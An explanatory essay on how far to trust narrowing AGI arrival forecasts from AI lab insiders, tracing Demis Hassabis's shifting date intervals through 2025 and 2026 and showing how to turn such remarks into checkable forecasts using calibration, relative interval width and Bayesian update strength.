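# How much to trust narrowing AGI date intervals from frontier lab insiders

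## What a narrowing date interval claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. It has no agreed test or arrival date. Insiders, meaning the leaders and employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models, often say in public when they expect AGI. They tend to give a date interval, which is a range of years in which they expect it to arrive. Outsiders give these intervals weight because insiders work with models that the public has not yet seen. A shorter interval is a stronger claim because it rules out more dates, and a listener has to judge whether the speaker has learned enough to make it.

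Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, has made at least half a dozen forecasts of when AGI will arrive since January 2025. In October 2026 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that it was two to three years away. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* quotes him from that profile as saying "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Two other reports of the interview, InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026) and 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), give the same figure, and all three compare it with an earlier forecast of three to five years. His earlier forecasts are less settled than this comparison suggests. Kanchwala also noted that news outlets disagree about the earlier figures, and the transcripts show why.

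### The record from January 2025 to October 2026

The three-to-five-year figure goes back at least to January 23, 2025, when Demis Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, "I think we're probably three to five years away" from AGI. He defined AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities. He said current models still lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory, and could not invent their own scientific hypotheses. His estimate may have started to lengthen soon afterwards. According to a Fortune headline of March 18, 2025, he gave humans "just over 5 years" before AI outsmarted them, though a headline is weak evidence for the exact number.

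A year later the sequence reversed. The same journalist interviewed Hassabis again at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* records his new estimate as "five to 10 years." The interval had grown from two years wide to five, and its near end had moved from January 2028 to January 2031. The earlier interval ends a year before the later one begins, so no arrival date could fall within both.

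A stricter definition of AGI might explain part of the gap. At Davos Hassabis stressed that he meant *all* human capabilities, including the creativity of an Einstein or a Picasso, and added the physical intelligence that robots would need. But a few weeks later, The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quoted him as saying "My definition of AGI has never changed."

Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported that Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade. In the World Economic Forum transcript of that session, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, reminded him that a year earlier he had put the chance at 50% by the end of the decade, and asked whether he stood by it. He answered, "I think I'm still on the same kind of timeline." He loosely endorsed the old figure she cited and did not state a new one.

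Hassabis's 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is still the only numerical probability tied to a year in his statements over this period. It leaves at most a 50% chance for all later dates combined. The five-to-ten-year interval begins in January 2031, so it could hold no more than 50% of the probability, and probably less, because some must be left for dates after 2036 and for AGI never arriving. The same cap applies to the interval from January 2025, which ends before 2030 does. Hassabis did not say that AGI was nearly certain to arrive in "five to ten years". He was also speaking loosely. Elsewhere in the Davos interview with Kantrowitz, he asked of the timeline for transformative AI, "Is it two years or five years?"

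In February he spoke at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Business Today (2026) quoted him as putting AGI "maybe in the next five to eight years." Outlook Business' *AGI among Most Momentous Periods in Human History, Requires Careful Navigation*, which appears to cover the same speech, gives the quote as "maybe within the next five years." These forecasts are very different, since the first range starts about where the second ends. In April, according to 澎湃新闻, he called AGI within five years very likely.

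By May the date had clearly come nearer. After he told Google's developer conference that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity," Axios' *DeepMind CEO* reported that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as possible. At Stanford he said 2030 "plus or minus a year," though the automated transcript published by McDowell (2026) gives the year as "20, 30." Stanford posted that transcript on June 18, and the remark has since been mistaken for a June forecast that went a step further than the one in May. The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (2026) dates the talk to May 22, within days of the Axios interview, and Fast Company Middle East has nearly the same phrase from him at about the same time, so he was repeating one forecast. Counted from May 2026, it also comes to roughly three to five years, which is probably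 where the "earlier" figure in the October stories comes from.

In August, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became the lab's chair and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He said then that AGI was "close at hand" (ANI, 2026, *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role*). Seven months earlier, at Davos, he had called existing systems "nowhere near" the standard he had in mind. So when he gave the October interval, he still held a senior post but no longer ran the lab day to day.

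Phrases such as "three to five years" hide how the forecasts relate to one another, because each counts from a different day. Converted to calendar dates, with "2030" read as the middle of that year, the main ones look like this:

| When he spoke | What he said | Calendar window | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | three to five years | January 2028 to January 2030 | 2 years |
| January 2026 | five to ten years | January 2031 to January 2036 | 5 years |
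| February 2026 | five to eight years (one of two reported versions) | February 2031 to February 2034 | 3 years |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | mid-2029 to mid-2031 | 2 years |
| October 2026 | two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 | 1 year |

Within 2026, the interval shrank from five years to one, and its midpoint moved from the middle of 2033 to the spring of 2029. "Nearer and nearer" describes that year well enough, but not the full 21 months. In January 2025 the midpoint was January 2029, so the forecast moved out by four and a half years, then came back to a date about three months later than where it began. The October 2026 interval lies entirely inside the one he gave in January 2025.

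### What an interval commits a speaker to

Hassabis attached no probability to any of the intervals in the table, so they are hard to fault. If AGI arrives in 2031, we can't tell whether "two to three years" was a bad forecast or a fair guess that happened to miss, because we don't know how sure he was.

Suppose an engineer forecasts the opening dates of ten unrelated construction projects. For each, the engineer gives an interval and a stated probability of 80% that it contains the true date. Five of the projects open within their intervals, so the hit rate, the share of intervals that contain the true value, is 50%. A forecaster is calibrated when the hit rate roughly matches the stated probability, which here would mean about eight hits. Bad luck could explain the shortfall, but if every 80% had been accurate and the projects were independent, there would be only about a 3% chance of five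 hits or fewer.

The likelier explanation is overprecision, which means being too certain that one's estimate is right. It leads people to give intervals that are too narrow for the probability they attach to them. The engineer could fix the calibration either by widening the 80% intervals or by keeping their width and calling them 50% intervals.

But calibration alone is a poor goal. An engineer who predicted that every project would open within the next thousand years would be right every time, but the predictions wouldn't help anyone plan. An interval's informativeness is how much it rules out, and a narrow interval is more informative than a wide one, provided it is right. Narrowing is therefore worth taking seriously, because a forecaster who moves from a five-year window to a one-year window and keeps the same hit rate has become much more useful.

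AGI can arrive only once, so an insider's date intervals can't be checked against a series of outcomes. Even a well-calibrated 80% interval misses one time in five, so AGI's arrival would not settle whether a particular insider's interval was too narrow. A miss by many years would be stronger evidence of this than a near miss, but most of the evidence has to come from something other than AGI's arrival date.

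### Too narrow, too early, or both

People who distrust forecasts that AGI will arrive soon often call them overconfident, a word that covers two faults. One is overprecision, which means giving too narrow an interval, and the other is optimism, which here means placing the date too early, whether or not anyone would welcome AGI. An interval can have either fault without the other.

In an invented example, the available evidence supports an 80% interval of 4 to 14 years from now. One insider gives an 80% interval of 8 to 10 years, which is centered correctly but only a fifth as wide as it should be. A second says 1 to 11 years, which is the right width but three years too early. A third says 2 to 3 years, which is both too narrow and too early. A listener who corrected the third forecast only by moving it several years later would still have an interval that was far too narrow.

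In a set of past forecasts, the direction of the misses helps to distinguish intervals that are too narrow from ones that are too optimistic. If two of the engineer's five missed projects opened before their intervals and three opened after, the intervals were mainly too narrow. If all five opened late, that would suggest optimism as well. A single forecast cannot show such a pattern, and an insider's forecast may unexpectedly turn out too cautious. If a system that meets Hassabis's definition arrives in early 2029, his October interval will contain the date, but his Davos interval will have been about two years too late.

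### Two readings of a shrinking interval

On the first reading, insiders narrow their intervals because they learn more as AGI approaches. Early on, a forecaster has to allow for unidentified obstacles. Later, some obstacles have been overcome, others have turned out not to matter, and the remaining work looks more like engineering that can be scheduled. People inside a lab would learn this first. Hassabis gave reasons of this sort in May. According to McDowell's transcript, he told the Stanford audience that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools, had become useful in people's work that year, and that several things he had thought further off had already arrived. He told Axios he was increasingly confident that the industry had found the right technical path. In January he had wanted "one or two more big breakthroughs", and a lab that had since made one would have good reason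 to shorten its forecast.

If insiders are narrowing their intervals because they have learned more, new intervals should mostly fall inside older ones. Revisions should follow identifiable events and should sometimes move the dates later as well as earlier, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should already have made it. Most importantly, the narrower intervals should turn out to be right as often as the wider ones.

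The second reading is that a run of impressive results has made the insider more confident than the results justify, so they narrow the range too much. If so, narrower intervals should contain the true date less often, new intervals should fall outside earlier ones, and the insider's list of unsolved problems should stay much the same. A public range can also shrink for reasons unrelated to belief. Hassabis, for example, told Axios that he had chosen some terms that were "a little bit provocative" to make governments and economists prepare.

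His own record doesn't clearly support either reading. The change from January 2025 to January 2026 fits the second, since the two intervals share no dates. But his estimate moved later, which is hard to reconcile with steadily growing confidence, and his list of missing abilities stayed much the same, with memory, reasoning and planning on it both times. The changes since then came with some reasons, of uneven quality. 澎湃新闻 ties the October figure partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company he also leads, but that progress is better evidence about drug discovery than about general intelligence. While discussing AI's effects on society at Stanford, where he saw "huge uncertainty," he complained that some of his peers were "way too certain" in their pronouncements. Yet in the same conversation he had predicted that AGI would arrive in 2030, give or take a year.

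To tell the two readings apart, a forecaster first restates the remark as a claim with a definition, two dates and a probability, so that someone can later mark it right or wrong. The forecaster then checks whether the interval shrank by more than the passage of time and the known news would explain. Results from other fields show how often experts' intervals contain the true value, and a cooperative insider can give a better interval under a fixed procedure. Finally, the forecaster scores the insider's earlier predictions, weighs what the insider may privately know against their motives for saying it, and combines the corrected interval with other people's forecasts.

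## Turning a public remark into a forecast that can be checked

When an insider says that AGI is two or three years away, the remark usually leaves out four things needed to score it later: which event the speaker means, how likely they think it is, the date the years are counted from, and the conditions they assume. A forecaster can fill these in, but must do so before anyone knows the outcome and must stay close to what the speaker said.

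Some insiders give nearly complete forecasts. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. By full automation, he meant that a leading model could train its own successor without human help. His forecast has an event, a probability and a deadline, but remarks about AGI rarely include all three.

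### Which event the speaker means

In March 2025, in a blog post about its advice to the White House, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already described the idea in more detail in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The system he described could do anything a person working at a computer can do and work alone on a task for days or weeks, and the company could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, brought these statements together in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* in November 2025.

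Hassabis's definition of AGI requires all human cognitive capabilities, including original scientific invention. A system might do the work of a thousand excellent researchers on problems people set for it, but never pose a deep new question of its own. It would come close to Amodei's description, but Hassabis would not call it AGI. However, he has not made speed or the number of copies part of his definition.

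OpenAI has named a narrower event, automated AI research by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, introduced the date as an internal goal and said of such dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them." A company can reasonably set a goal it has less than an even chance of reaching, so a forecaster who records this one as a prediction should note that it was stated as a goal. People can also dispute whether even a narrow event has happened. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a similar milestone a 43% chance, citing deep uncertainty over whether the system described in a lab's announcement was really "autonomous."

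Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, pointed out that people who discuss AI "timelines" may mean the time until a capability, an effect on the physical world, the moment when humans drop out of AI research, or the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Evidence about one of these can be weak evidence about another. In November 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Several forecasters then brought forward their dates for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that the study concerned only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait usually accept that this automation may come soon. They doubt the next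 step, to AI that beats experts in other fields, because those fields may need data that AI researchers can't easily collect.

### What happens when the definition slides

OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Brockman said of that definition, "I think we're there."

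Brockman was much vaguer about whether this was a formal declaration. He said the term AGI, which had once mattered in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, no longer triggered anything there, and he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept." Siegler (2026) quoted these remarks from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. He also observed that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had joined Brockman in presenting the launch as a moment people might later recognize as AGI's arrival.

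A month later Hassabis said AGI was still two to three years away. The two men may not disagree much about what AI can do, since they use different thresholds for AGI. But anyone who accepted Brockman's arrival date would have to score every interval Hassabis gave in 2025 and 2026 as too late, because the earliest begins in January 2028.

A loose definition of AGI can hide much of the uncertainty in a forecast. Suppose an executive has good reason to expect AI that can do most office work between 2027 and 2029, AI that originates major science between 2029 and 2034, and AI that does both and also runs capable robots between 2031 and 2039. If the executive says "AGI by 2029, maybe 2027," the stated range is two years, but a listener who doesn't know which system the executive means has to allow for 2027 to 2039, a range of twelve years. An executive who switches from the third definition to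 the first also shortens the interval from eight years to two and moves it closer, without having learned anything. And without a fixed definition, the executive can call whatever exists in 2029 AGI.

The meaning of more concrete claims can also shift after they are made. According to Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Amodei said that his forecast of AI writing 90% of code had come true within Anthropic. When his interviewer asked whether he meant all the code there, he answered that it held "on many teams." The remedy is to write down the definition on the day of the remark and judge the forecast by it, whatever the speaker says later.

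### How sure the speaker is

Words are a poor substitute for a numerical probability because people can mean very different odds by the same phrase. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, gave an example in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 he and his colleagues had called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility." Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

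The width of an interval is an unreliable guide to the speaker's confidence. *When 90% Confidence Intervals Are 50% Certain* (Teigen and Jørgensen, 2005) reports experiments in which people answered general-knowledge questions with intervals at different requested confidence levels. The width hardly changed with the level requested, and people asked for 90% intervals could turn out to be only about 50% confident in them. So when an insider says "two to three years" without being asked for a confidence level, a listener can't tell from the one-year gap whether to write down 50%, 80% or 90%. The participants were not forecasting their own industry, and an insider might take more care, but nothing in a press interview requires it.

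Anthropic's forecast shows how much the wording can vary within a single company. Its March 2025 blog post said "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, but the document it submitted to the White House said such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027." Amodei's essay had said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer. Greenblatt read "expect" as a probability above 50%. He thought "could" and "pretty well on track," another of the company's phrases, fitted something more like 25%. The submission also stated flatly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration," which he took to mean perhaps 80% by January 2029.

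If powerful AI has not arrived by mid-2027, a company that gave it a 25% chance should lose very little credibility, while one that gave it 80% should lose much more. Saying only that it "could" arrive by then is safer for the speaker, because almost no outcome can refute that claim. Greenblatt said he was using about 50% as a working figure, so a reader who prefers 25% can redo his assessment with that number.

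### The starting date and the conditions

People sometimes get the starting date wrong, as when they dated Hassabis's May remark at Stanford to June. For a forecast of "two to three years", a one-month error moves both ends of a window that is only twelve months wide. The forecaster should count from the day the speaker made the remark, if it is known, and otherwise from the day of publication.

Phrases such as "early 2027" need an end date as well. Greenblatt read it as the first third of the year, then charitably extended it to the first half. He also had to decide what counts as arrival, because a company could train powerful AI months before releasing it. He understood Anthropic to have forecast that the systems would exist, without promising to release them.

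Conditions are harder to pin down because speakers seldom mention them. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, does state its main one. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts are among the best specified in the field, though the first uses "likely" instead of a numerical probability.

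A condition such as "if nobody pauses development" can change the meaning of a forecast. Suppose an insider gives AGI a 60% chance by the end of 2029 if there is no pause, and would give it 10% if there were one. If the chance of a pause is 25%, the overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. AGI by that date is then slightly less likely than not, although the insider's remark makes it sound more likely than not. If a pause happens, the 60% forecast is void and doesn't count for or against the insider. The written forecast should therefore state how long a delay, and at how many companies, would count as a pause. Otherwise, an insider whose date had passed could blame any brief delay.

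A checkable forecast should also state what it assumes about computing power and government action. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an April 2026 post about software engineering (SWE), Greenblatt said he expected growth in computing power to start slowing within about three years, as chip production or investment reached its limits. His dates accounted for that slowdown but mostly left out aggressive government action to slow AI, which he said was possibly a mistake. An insider who tells a newspaper "two to three years" may have assumed anything about either.

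### A worked case: powerful AI by early 2027

Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research is the fullest attempt to make an insider's forecast checkable. He thought Amodei's description implied that the AI could do three things. It could carry AI research forward without human help, at least as fast as people would have. It could do virtually all the scientific research and development that people can do remotely, at any one company in most relevant fields. It could also do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI systems obviously could not do any of these by the start of July 2027, he would count the forecast as false.

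Under that wording, an AI that could run AI research in July 2027 but could not do most office jobs would neither clearly meet nor clearly fail the forecast. Greenblatt partly resolved this ambiguity by singling out the automation of AI research as the least that Anthropic had predicted and the part that employees of AI companies could judge most easily.

He did not want to wait until July 2027 to learn something, and Anthropic had published few nearer predictions, so he used the *AI 2027* scenario to work out what its forecast implied for earlier dates. He judged that AI in October 2025 had reached about the level the scenario gave for June 2025. In the scenario, getting from that level to powerful AI takes 27 months, from June 2025 to September 2027. Anthropic's forecast left only 17 months, from October 2025 to March 2027, so he compressed the scenario's steps into about 60% of the time.

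| Month | How much faster AI makes research engineers | What AI can do by then |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually completes tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | | Does all or virtually all research engineering |
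| February 2027 | | Does all or virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | | Meets the description of powerful AI |

These milestones are Greenblatt's and Anthropic never adopted them, so missing one would count against his reconstruction as well as against the company.

His own probability for powerful AI by early 2027 was about 6%. He based this mainly on METR's record of the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a person would take. If that trend continued to the end of 2026, AI would complete tasks of about 16 hours with a 50% success rate, which is far from fully replacing research engineers. One objection is that AI would speed up its own development and break the trend. He replied that even a tenfold speedup of engineers might make AI progress only about 70% faster, since research also depends on other inputs, such as computing power. He was more sympathetic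 to doubts about the trend itself, because AI had been doing this sort of work for only about 18 months.

He also said in advance that if something like the June 2026 milestone came true, he would raise his 6% to perhaps 15%, which is less than a threefold increase in the odds. He expected stubborn last problems to remain between AI that greatly helps engineers and AI that replaces them, and thought powerful AI might then take another year or more.

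### What has happened since

Progress has been faster than Greenblatt expected. In November 2025, his typical expectation was that AI would make engineers at the leading companies 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026. By April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he thought Anthropic's research engineers had already reached that speedup. It is also very close to the March figure in the timeline he had built for Anthropic's forecast.

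Anthropic's own figure at the time was much higher. It reported a fourfold "productivity uplift" from a model called Mythos Preview but didn't make clear what that meant. Greenblatt pointed out that it could mean staff worked as if they had four hours for every one, the company had in effect four times as many people, or last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. Only the first would have startled him. He said it would cut his median wait for his main research milestone from five years to two and a half. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* was more careful. It reported that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

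In April, Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to about 26%. He also introduced a weaker milestone, the point at which a company would do better to dismiss all its human AI researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. He gave that 30% by the same date, with a median of early 2031. He said that the new milestone was easier and gave separate figures for the two, so readers can see that the new definition doesn't account for the rise from 15% to 26%. He did not update the 6% in that post, which forecast different events. The 26% can also be compared with Clark's 60% for nearly the same event and deadline. The comparison shows a large disagreement between an insider and an informed outsider, which looser wording would have hidden.

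In November, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much researchers' labor would have to speed up to produce that change. Better algorithms account for only part of AI progress, so doubling the overall pace through research alone requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If experiments depend equally on labor and computing power, that takes a four- to ninefold speedup of labor, and more because the easy discoveries are made first. Cotra estimated a labor speedup of about ten times, while Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. Greenblatt's timeline had about five times for September.

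On that measure, Anthropic's forecast looks on schedule or ahead of it. The measure is shaky, though. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, called the estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Tadepalli thought extra computing power for experiments probably explained part of the acceleration. A speedup also doesn't show that AI can finish many-month tasks unaided, which the September milestone also required. A forecaster in December 2026 should probably give a higher probability than Greenblatt's 6%. But the forecast stays open until July 2027, and it requires AI to replace researchers, not just make them ten times as fast.

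### A record card for Hassabis's October remark

A forecaster can treat Hassabis's latest interval the same way. The card below separates what he said from what the forecaster added.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet |
| Remark | AGI is two to three years away (*The Wall Street Journal*, October 2026) |
| Event, from his earlier statements | One system with all human cognitive capabilities, including the invention of new scientific hypotheses |
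| Window | October 2028 to October 2029 |
| Stated probability | None |
| Stated conditions | None |
| Conditions added | No halt of six months or more at most leading labs; no prolonged fall in the supply of AI chips |
| Test added | Independent specialists find no major kind of mental work in which it falls clearly short of skilled people, and credit it with an important hypothesis that no person suggested |
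| Arrival date added | The day the system first existed, even if the lab released it later |
| Judging date added | End of April 2030, to allow six months for evidence about unreleased systems |
| Position at the time | Google DeepMind listed its Gemini 4 Argon model as below its thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research (FutureSearch) |
| Reading 1: even odds | At least a 50% chance of AGI by the end of October 2029 |
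| Reading 2: firm window | An 80% chance that AGI arrives inside the window |
| Reading 3: robots included | At least a 50% chance by the end of October 2029 of a system that also has the physical intelligence robots need |

The even-odds reading fits his record best. It moves the even-odds date he loosely endorsed at Davos from the end of 2030 to October 2029, 14 months earlier, which suits his talk of nearer dates. The firm window would mean that in nine months he had gone from 50% by the end of 2030 to at least 80% by October 2029. That is possible, but he has not said anything that strong. The version with robots is on the card because he brought up physical intelligence at Davos, but it is the least likely of the three, since his definition a year earlier covered only cognitive abilities.

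The choice of reading affects the verdict. If a system passed the cognitive test in mid-2028, Hassabis would be right on the even-odds reading but would have missed the firm window by a few months. The version with robots would still be undecided. If the system came in 2031, the firm window would look much too narrow. The even-odds forecast would also have missed, but a calibrated forecaster misses about half of such forecasts.

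## Testing whether a narrower interval reflects new information

In January 2026, Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away. By October, he put it two to three years away. People usually give narrower ranges for nearer events, so the drop from a five-year range to a one-year range may not mean that he had learned a great deal. A forecaster should first work out how much of the narrowing comes from the nearer date alone. It also helps to put both intervals on a calendar and compare how far the speaker's beliefs have moved with how much certainty the speaker has gained.

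### Separating a nearer date from added precision

An interval's relative width is its upper end divided by its lower end, both measured from the day of the forecast. If a contractor estimates one to two months for a kitchen and five to ten years for a bridge, both estimates have a relative width of 2, even though the second range is sixty times as wide. If the contractor later said that the bridge was one to two years from completion, the range would have shrunk from five years to one with no gain in relative precision.

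To apply this to AGI, suppose the waiting time is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits waiting times, which can't be negative but can be very long. The median is then the interval's geometric midpoint, which is the square root of the product of its two ends. If *m* is the geometric midpoint and *r* is the relative width, the width in years is *m* × (√*r* − 1/√*r*).

Hassabis's January interval of 5–10 years has a geometric midpoint of 7.1 years and a relative width (upper bound divided by lower bound) of 2. His October interval of 2–3 years has a midpoint of 2.4 years and a relative width of 1.5. The interval became five times narrower because the midpoint fell by a factor of 2.9 and the term that depends on relative width fell by a factor of 1.7. On a log scale, about two thirds of the narrowing comes from the nearer date and one third from added precision. If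 he had brought the date nearer but kept a relative width of 2, his October interval would have been about 1.7–3.5 years.

Nine months of waiting would only have turned Hassabis's "five to ten years" into 4.25 to 9.25 years, which is still five years wide. He also moved the midpoint almost four years earlier on the calendar. That shift needs evidence too, but the evidence could justify expecting AGI sooner without justifying more confidence about when it will arrive.

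The remaining third is fragile because people speak in whole years. Had he said "two to four years," the relative width would have been 2, as in January, with no gain in precision. His other forecasts suggest he may not choose these numbers very precisely.

| Forecast | Geometric midpoint | Relative width |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025: three to five years | 3.9 years | 1.7 |
| January 2026: five to ten years | 7.1 years | 2.0 |
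| February 2026: five to eight years (one of two reported versions) | 6.3 years | 1.6 |
| May 2026: mid-2029 to mid-2031 | 4.0 years | 1.6 |
| October 2026: two to three years | 2.4 years | 1.5 |

The midpoints of his five intervals vary almost threefold, but the relative widths all stay between 1.5 and 2. That similarity in width looks more like a habit of speech than five separate estimates of his uncertainty.

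Whether the forecast changed mainly in width or in date also depends on the baseline. News reports compared the October figure with an earlier "three to five years." If that means the January 2025 forecast, Hassabis moved the start of the window nine months later and the end three months earlier, so he narrowed the window but hardly changed the date. If it means the May 2026 forecast, he moved the start about nine months earlier and the end about 21 months earlier, which is mostly a change of date.

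Forecasters who publish full probability distributions give much wider ranges. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August 2026, gives the dates by which each forecaster saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that an "Automated Coder" would exist. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, had the narrowest 80% interval, from January 2027 to April 2030. Brendan Halstead's ran to January 2050 and Eli Lifland's to October 2070.

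The relative widths of these intervals are very large, about 9 for Kokotajlo and above 50 for Halstead and Lifland, partly because the lower ends were only months away. Comparing the upper end with the middle avoids that problem. Kokotajlo's 90% date was about three times as far off as his 50% date, Halstead's about ten times and Lifland's about thirteen. The upper end of Hassabis's October interval is only 1.2 times as far off as its midpoint. If he meant it as an 80% interval, he was claiming far more precision than these three forecasters, even though they had built a detailed model and his milestone is harder than theirs.

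### Comparing the intervals on a calendar

The January interval runs from January 2031 to January 2036. The October interval runs from October 2028 to October 2029, ending 15 months before the January interval begins. How much they conflict depends on how sure Hassabis was of each.

Suppose both were 80% intervals, with 10% of the probability on either side. Under the lognormal assumption, the January forecast implied about a 1% chance of AGI by October 2029, and the October forecast implied 90%. By Bayes' rule, a person's new odds equal the old odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Going from 1% to 90% takes evidence that is about 900 times likelier if AGI arrives by October 2029 than if it doesn't. Ten independent findings, each twice as likely if AGI arrives by then, would be just enough.

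The 1% figure assumes a lognormal distribution, which has thin tails at these widths. But whatever the distribution's shape, an 80% interval with equal tails would have left at most 10% for all dates before January 2031. Even if that whole 10% fell before October 2029, Hassabis would have needed evidence with a strength of 81.

Looser readings make the change much easier to explain:

| How to read the two forecasts | Chance of AGI by October 2029, as of January | Same chance, as of October | Strength of evidence needed |
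|---|---|---|---|
| 90% intervals | 0.1% | 95% | Over 10,000 |
| 80% intervals | 1% | 90% | About 900 |
| 50% intervals | 11% | 75% | About 25 |
| Even odds by the end of 2030, then by October 2029 | About a third | 50% | About 2 |

The last row uses the 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 that Hassabis loosely endorsed at Davos. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the probability could then fall in the five-to-ten-year range. Fitting a lognormal to those figures gives a 31% to 37% chance by October 2029. Only modest evidence is needed to raise that to 50%, and a good year for AI agents could provide it.

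On the stricter readings, a gap this large has three possible explanations. Hassabis may have received major news, such as the one or two big breakthroughs he still wanted in January. He may have changed the event he was forecasting, for example by dropping the physical intelligence he had added at Davos, although he said in February that his definition had never changed. Or the January interval may have been too narrow for the confidence a listener would attach to it. The third explanation has the most direct support, because the probability he endorsed at Davos rules out reading the interval as an 80% interval.

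The same thing had already happened in the opposite direction. If "three to five years" in January 2025 was an 80% interval, it implied only about a 1.4% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2031. A year later, his whole range lay after that date. Any forecaster might have one large surprise, but two in 21 months, in opposite directions, suggest that listeners should never have treated these ranges as firm.

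His May forecast makes the last update smaller. If "2030, plus or minus a year" was an 80% interval, it gave AGI roughly a one-in-five chance of arriving by October 2029. Going from there to 90% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 36, rather than 900. A forecaster should therefore compare each remark with the one just before it as well as with the most striking earlier one.

### How far a belief should move

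A rational forecaster's uncertainty should fall on average as evidence arrives, but a surprise can raise it. An engineer who is nearly certain that a design will work becomes less certain when the prototype fails. So it was not in itself a mistake for Hassabis to widen his interval between January 2025 and January 2026.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a test. It requires a series of probabilities from one person for an event that either happens or doesn't. At probability *p*, the person's uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

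For example, before two coin tosses, the chance of two heads is 1/4, so uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero and the movement is (1/4)², or 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 1/2 and then goes to either 0 or 1, so the movement is 1/16 + 4/16, or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty. A first head raises uncertainty from 3/16 to 4/16, but uncertainty still falls on average because a first tail removes it completely.

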